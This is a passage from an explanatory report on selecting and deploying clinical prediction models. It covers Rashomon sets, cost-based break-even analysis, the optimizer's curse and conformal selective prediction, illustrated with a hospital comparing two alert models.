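A sensible compromise is to split the estimate into parts and measure the ones that can be measured. Jackson and colleagues suggest using randomised trials to check single components of a risk model, such as how much an AI system helps beginners with one task. Analysts can also vary each uncertain number to see how much the total changes, since an error in a number that barely affects the total matters little. Stating estimates as numbers makes them easier to check later. If experts predict that damage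 will rise tenfold and it stays the same, they were clearly wrong, whereas a prediction of a "significant" rise is much harder to refute.

The hospital can use its silent trial in the same way to correct estimates that it can't yet replace. Suppose the staff gave 80% ranges for ten quantities, and only five of the true values fell inside. Well-calibrated staff would do that badly only about 3% of the time, so the ranges are probably too narrow. If they behave like 50% ranges, the analyst can use the IDEA protocol's formula to widen them by a factor of 80/50, or 1.6. For a remaining estimate of 30 harmed patients a year, a range of 20 to 50 would become 14 to 62. The best guess would stay at 30, and the trial doesn't directly test it.

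## How expert estimates decide which model is deployed

A hospital can use estimates of the shares, error rates and costs to choose a model. Experts can't examine every model that a training procedure might produce, so the hospital first uses test error to narrow them down to a manageable number.

### The Rashomon set

Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, define the Rashomon set, the group of models whose error is close to the best, like this:

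Rashomon set = all models h in H with L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε

H is the kind of model, such as neural networks of one design. L is the average loss on recorded data, h₀ is the model with the lowest loss, and ε is the margin. The statistician Leo Breiman named the set after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four accounts of a murder contradict each other.

A computer can list the whole set for small decision trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes an algorithm that produces the trees in order, starting with the best, and stops at the margin or after a chosen number of trees. Nobody can list the whole set for neural networks. According to Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, developers usually settle for a sample of retrained copies that fall within the margin.

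The hospital can then choose a model in four steps:

1. Train many models and keep those with an acceptable test error.
2. Remove any that fail the stress tests that domain experts have chosen.
3. Estimate the deployment risk of each remaining model, and rank them.
4. Compare the best one with deploying nothing.

Heilmann and colleagues note that developers can already choose within the set by interpretability, fairness or robustness. The procedure above uses deployment risk instead.

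The pass marks in step 2 suit faults that would be unacceptable however rare they were, because a strict pass mark doesn't depend on how common a situation is. Suppose the hospital rejects any model that misses more than 40 urgent cases per 1,000 patients on the new ward. Model A misses 60, so the hospital deploys Model B. But if only 5% of patients come from the new ward, A has the lower overall risk. Weaknesses that would be acceptable if rare should count in step 3, which uses the expert's estimate of how often they occur.

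A group of hospitals that wants one model for all its sites must also decide which sites' errors to consider. Heilmann and colleagues study federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their records. Because a model with a good average result can fail at a site with unusual patients, they define three versions of the Rashomon set. A model can qualify based on its average result across all sites, its results at a chosen proportion of them, or its result at one particular site.

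### How wide the first margin should be

Model B has a test error of 8%, against 6% for Model A, so a margin of less than two percentage points would exclude it before any expert saw it. Researchers use quite different margins:

- *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) keeps models whose error is within three percentage points of the best.
- *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) keeps models whose squared error is within 15% of the best. This admitted 16 models on one dataset and 27 on another.
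- Lockfisch and colleagues set the margin at the point where the confidence intervals of two models' error rates stop overlapping.

If the hospital applied these rules to its own error rates, with 95% confidence intervals, the results would be:

| Rule | Highest error allowed when the best is 6% | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 percentage points | 9% | Kept |
| Within 15% of the best | 6.9% | Excluded |
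| Overlapping intervals, 1,000 test patients | About 9.5% | Kept |
| Overlapping intervals, 10,000 test patients | About 7% | Excluded |

With the interval rule, more test data makes the hospital more likely to discard B, the model it should deploy, because the extra data only confirms that B makes more mistakes on the old kind of patient. The rule is still a sensible way to find models that can't be distinguished by a test, which is what Lockfisch and colleagues wanted to study.

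*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) gives a statistical reason for a wider margin. In a limited sample, a model that belongs to the set can by chance perform slightly too badly to qualify, so the margin has to allow for this. The allowance wouldn't help Model B much, because its test error really is higher.

The hospital could instead derive a limit from costs. If a share q of patients comes from the new ward, Model A costs 250 + 1,050q per 1,000 patients. Consider a rival that costs k on the existing wards. Even if it made no mistakes at all on the new ward, its total would be (1 − q) · k. It therefore can't beat Model A if:

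k ≥ (250 + 1,050q) / (1 − q)

At a share of 20%, this limit is 575 units, and at 30% it is about 807. Model B's cost on the existing wards is 365 units, well below both limits, so it stays in. The hospital could lower the limit somewhat, since no real model will be perfect on the new ward. But the first cut is meant to remove models that couldn't turn out best under any plausible assumption, so a high limit is acceptable.

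Even a generous margin can be misleading if the loss doesn't match how the hospital will use the model. Jain and colleagues consider programmes with a fixed number of places, which go to the patients with the highest scores, so only the order of the scores matters. A model that gives everyone a probability close to 50% has a poor loss, but it may still put the patients in the right order.

Another limitation is that all the candidates may share a fault. Jain and colleagues simulated a hospital programme for patients with chronic illnesses, using four ways of generating models with nearly equal loss. Even in the fairest selection these methods produced, the chosen Black patients had about 1.2 times as many active chronic illnesses as the chosen White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. An ideal selection with the same number of qualified patients had a ratio of about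 0.9, but it used hindsight about who was ill, so a real model might not reach it. Still, if experts find the same serious fault in every candidate, the hospital needs new candidates rather than the least bad of the existing ones.

### The break-even point for Models A and B

Suppose both models reach the final ranking. Their costs per 1,000 patients are:

- Model A: 250 + 1,050q
- Model B: 365 + 115q

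These are equal when q = 115 / 935, or about 12%. Below that share A is cheaper, and above it B is cheaper. The three experts who estimated the share gave best guesses of 10%, 20% and 30%:

| Share from the new ward | Model A | Model B | Cheaper model | Extra cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 355 | 376.5 | A | 21.5 |
| 20% | 460 | 388 | B | 72 |
| 30% | 565 | 399.5 | B | 165.5 |

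In decision theory, regret is the extra loss from making the wrong choice. Over the experts' range, the largest regret is about 22 units for choosing B and about 166 for choosing A. The hospital should therefore choose B unless it has good reason to think the share will be near 10%.

The hospital can also work out how much a better estimate would be worth. Suppose the three shares are equally likely. B is the wrong choice only if the share is 10%, in which case it costs 21.5 units more per 1,000 patients than the better model. The average regret from choosing B is therefore 21.5 / 3, or about 7 units per 1,000 patients. Perfect knowledge of the share could save at most that much on average, which is about a third of the cost of one missed case. A second round of elicitation would probably cost more than that, at least in a small hospital.

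The cost ratio matters even less at a share of 20%. Across all patients, the models then make these errors per 1,000:

- Model A: 20 missed cases and 60 false alarms
- Model B: 16 missed cases and 68 false alarms

If a missed case is r times as bad as a false alarm, B is better when 16r + 68 < 20r + 60, or r is greater than 2. The hospital can therefore choose B even though doctors may disagree about whether a missed case is 10 or 50 times as bad. At a share of 15%, B is better only if r is above about 5.6. At 10%, Model A makes slightly fewer errors of both kinds, so it is better for any r.

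An expert's estimate only needs to be precise enough to decide which model to deploy. Here, the choice changes when the new ward's share of patients passes about one in eight, so the difference between 10% and 15% matters but the difference between 18% and 25% doesn't. An analyst could therefore ask the head nurse whether more than about one patient in eight will come from the new ward, rather than asking for an exact figure.

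The hospital would do better to test Model A on more records than to refine the nurse's estimate of the share. At a share of 20%, and with A's false alarms unchanged, A would be cheaper than Model B if it missed fewer than 42 urgent cases per 1,000 patients on the new ward. The estimate is 60, but if that comes from 500 borrowed records, the standard error is about 11 per 1,000, so 42 is less than two standard errors away.

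The comparison so far assumes that the hospital should deploy one of the models. It could instead let the staff carry on as they are, which isn't the same as flagging nobody, because nurses notice many urgent cases themselves. Suppose the staff now miss 25 urgent cases per 1,000 patients and examine 20 patients unnecessarily. These errors total 520 units, so Model B would reduce the total by 132. But if the staff miss only 15 and examine 40 unnecessarily, the total is 340, and neither model is worth deploying.

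For a fair comparison, the hospital has to estimate what happens on a ward that uses the model, as well as the model's errors. Nurses may catch some of the cases it misses, but they may also look less carefully at patients it hasn't flagged.

### What modellers choose when they have only the metrics

People who see only models' technical scores may disagree about which model is best. In *Subjectivity in Unsupervised Machine Learning Model Selection*, Chen and Cummings (2023) gave the same metrics to 33 people with some machine learning experience, most of them students, and asked them to choose among hidden Markov models. These models explain a sequence of observations by a smaller number of hidden states. A model with more states usually fits the data better but is more complicated.

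The researchers had trained the models on recordings of a computer game but did not tell the participants this, or what the models were for. The participants saw several standard scores that reward accuracy and penalise complexity. They also saw which model had the best average result, the most consistent results and the best worst-case result when tested on different parts of the data.

In one of the three scenarios, the same model was both the most consistent and the best in the worst case, and 31 of the 33 people chose it. In the other two, different models did best on the three tests, and the choices varied. For the smallest dataset, 13 people chose the model with only two hidden states, the simplest possible. One of them often preferred simplicity to accuracy. Another participant rejected the same model because explaining everything with two variables sounded dangerous.

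Chen and Cummings asked participants to rate the importance of four criteria in each scenario, and classed nearly 40% of them as inconsistent because their preferences changed so much. Ten participants said they wanted more context, such as where people would use the model.

The study can't show that context would have produced agreement, because nobody received any. The models also had no right answers to predict, so the case for one model over another was less clear than for a sepsis alert. But the disagreement is understandable, because whether consistency matters more than average accuracy depends on how much harm a bad result would do, and the metrics don't measure that. Chen and Cummings recommend that developers report and justify such choices. A hospital could go further and write down its shares, the harm it assigns to bad results, and its ranking rule before it sees how the candidate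 models perform.

### Searching with human judgements

Ranking models by estimated risk is much harder when people have to study each model than when a computer can run all the tests. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) developed an algorithm that uses only a few human evaluations to look for a model that is accurate and easy for people to follow.

Their algorithm works as follows:

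1. Train several hundred varied models and keep those above an accuracy threshold. The threshold was between 75% and 95%, depending on the dataset.
2. Show people one of the models and measure how long they take to work out its prediction for a given case. A shorter time gives the model a better score.
3. Predict the times for the untested models with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that bases each prediction on similar models and attaches an uncertainty to it. Here, models are similar if they rely on similar features.
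4. Test the model with the smallest value of μ − κσ. Here μ is the predicted time, σ is its uncertainty, and κ sets how much the search favours uncertain models. The researchers used κ = 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget for human studies runs out, then choose the best model found.

In simulations, Lage and colleagues replaced the human score with something a computer could count, such as the number of features a decision tree uses. Ten evaluations chosen by the algorithm led to better models than ten chosen at random. They then ran the search with machine learning researchers on two datasets, and the researchers responded faster as it went on. One search ended with the smallest trees and the other with the trees that used the fewest features, so no single formula for simplicity would have suited both.

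In another simulation, Lage and colleagues found that measuring the right quantity on a few examples could identify good models better than measuring the wrong quantity precisely. This is a reason to prefer a rough estimate of deployment risk to an exact test error, unless the estimate is badly biased.

They also tried online crowd workers in a pilot study, but the workers' results varied too much for the search to be worthwhile. They recommend testing with the model's intended users, who should know the task better and be more patient.

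An expert's estimate of deployment risk could replace the response time. Lage and colleagues did not test this extension, though they say that other tasks and measures could replace theirs. In this version, μ is the predicted deployment risk of a model that the experts haven't assessed. Suppose the Gaussian process predicts a risk of 400 ± 20 for one model and 430 ± 60 for another. The values of μ − σ are 380 and 370, so the experts should assess the second model next. Its predicted risk is higher, but its greater uncertainty gives it a better chance of having a very low risk.

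The extension would be wasteful for Models A and B. The experts need to estimate the shares and costs only once, and a computer can then calculate the risk of every candidate that has been through the stress tests. The search makes more sense when a person must judge each model's output, for example when doctors have to read medical advice from several versions of a language model.

The method also assumes that similar models have similar risks. Underspecification makes this doubtful, since two models that differ only in their random seed can behave differently on unfamiliar patients. The Gaussian process might then predict a low risk, with little uncertainty, for a model that the experts would reject. The hospital should therefore have the experts assess the selected model directly before deploying it.

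### Why the lowest estimate is usually too low

A hospital that picks the model with the lowest estimated risk tends to pick one whose risk it has underestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this problem for decisions in general.

Suppose ten models all have a true risk of 400 units, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 50. The lowest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean:

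400 − 1.54 · 50 = 323

The lowest estimate would average about 372 with two models and about 275 with a hundred. A wide first margin therefore makes the selected model's estimate more optimistic, because it leaves more candidates. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler note that the bias is smaller when the true values of the options are further apart.

The ten models are equally good, so picking the one with the lowest estimate is no worse than picking any other. The low estimate does harm in step 4, however. If working without a model costs 360 units, the hospital will probably deploy a model that costs 400 because it expects the cost to be about 323.

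The ranking is also less reliable when some estimates are less certain than others. Suppose the hospital knows from long experience that one model has a risk of 380. The other nine each have a true risk of 400, and their estimates have the same errors as before. At least one of those nine estimates will fall below 380 about 98% of the time, so the hospital will nearly always reject the best model in favour of one it knows little about.

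The bias can occur even with a single candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies language models that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep those that appear to help. A similar calculation applies to a hospital that deploys a model only if it looks better than current practice. Suppose the model is actually 50 units worse, and the estimate again has a standard deviation of 50. The hospital will deploy it about 16% of the time, and in those cases the estimate will be too low by about 76 units on average.

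Errors that affect all the models equally don't add to this bias. If an expert's mistake raises every candidate's estimated risk by 30 units, their order stays the same. If three-quarters of the variance in the ten models' errors is shared, the winner's estimate averages about 362 instead of 323. A shared error can still lead to the wrong choice between deploying a model and deploying none.

One remedy is to move each estimate towards the average of all the candidates:

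corrected estimate = average + w · (estimate − average)

Here w is the variance of the true risks divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. In the example with ten equal models, the true risks don't vary, so w is 0 and every corrected estimate is about 400. If the true risks had a standard deviation of 50, the same as the errors, w would be 0.5, and an estimate of 320 would become 360. An analyst can estimate the variance of the true risks by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the estimates, though ten models are a small sample. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which applies the same principle.

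The hospital can also re-estimate the winner's risk with data that was not used to select it. This removes the bias from chance errors in the first dataset. However, *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that a large bias can remain if the estimation method is systematically wrong. In its example, a formula is very accurate on past treatments but badly wrong about the one treatment it ranks highest. Similarly, new records from the existing wards can't correct a mistaken estimate of what happens on the new ward. To correct it, the hospital needs records from the new ward or, failing that, a new group of experts who did not help choose the model.

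Statisticians have developed more formal corrections. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, calculate the expected bias and subtract it, which avoids repeating the selection on many parts of the data. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, provide valid confidence intervals for the winner, even when the candidates' errors are related. Such corrections can make the estimate so much more variable that it's no longer clear whether to deploy the winner at all (*Valuing Winners*, 2026). A hospital in that position doesn't have enough evidence to decide, and a silent trial of the winner would be a reasonable next step.

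### Deciding case by case

A hospital doesn't always have to use one model for everybody. It could run Model A on the existing wards and Model B on the new one, if it can maintain both. At a share of 20%, this would cost:

0.8 · 250 + 0.2 · 480 = 296

That is 92 units less than using B for everyone, and the total is lower than with either model alone at any share between 0% and 100%. The hospital would no longer need the nurse's estimate of the share to choose a model, but it would still need the nurse to point out that the new ward's patients are different.

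Often no such convenient boundary exists. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, describe a method for deciding whether to trust a model on each new case or leave that case to a person. The hospital needs:

- a set of n calibration cases with known outcomes, which played no part in training
- a loss L between 0 and 1 for the model's result on each of them
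- a score s for each case that predicts how large the loss will be, where lower means safer
- a limit α on the average loss

The model makes the decision for a new case only if:

(1 + the sum of L over calibration cases with a score no higher than the new case's) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The 1 in the formula accounts for the largest possible loss on the new case. Suppose the hospital assigns a loss of 1 to a missed case and 0.05 to a false alarm, in line with its cost ratio of 20. It has 999 calibration cases and sets α at 0.01. The total loss among the calibration cases that look at least as safe as the new one can then be at most 9. Seven missed cases and 40 false alarms would reach this limit. Staff themselves would handle any patient with a higher score.

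If the new and old cases are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information, the average loss from the model's decisions is at most α, or 200 per 1,000 patients in the hospital's units. Cases that go to a person count as zero in this average. The proof uses a nonnegative number E, built so that the loss L times E averages at most 1. The hospital trusts the model only when E is at least 1/α. In those cases L is at most α · L · E, so the average loss can't exceed α.

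The guarantee holds even if the score predicts losses badly, but then the model will handle fewer cases. The model may still handle a few very risky cases, because the guarantee limits the total loss. Bai and Jin therefore offer a second version, which limits the average loss among the cases the model handles.

They tested both versions on drug discovery, predictions of how long patients stay in intensive care, and chest X-ray reports written by a language model. The losses stayed close to or below the chosen limits. In the X-ray test, 100 calibration cases were enough to achieve this.

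For a new population, the method needs reweighting similar to Ulichney and Coston's, and it also assumes that the link between inputs and outcomes stays the same. If the model has no data on which patients on the new ward take beta blockers, this assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

The method's user also has to choose the loss. For the intensive-care predictions, Bai and Jin used the squared error, which penalizes a stay four days longer than predicted the same as one four days shorter. A bed manager might consider the longer stay worse, because it can leave the next patient without a bed. For the X-ray reports, they used a weighted sum of missed and false findings, but a radiologist might choose different weights.

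Changing the loss changes which patients the model handles. If the hospital's doctors decided that a missed case was only five times as bad as a false alarm, each false alarm would have a loss of 0.2. The same seven missed cases and 40 false alarms would then have a total loss of 15 instead of 9, and the hospital would have to have its staff handle more of the patients.
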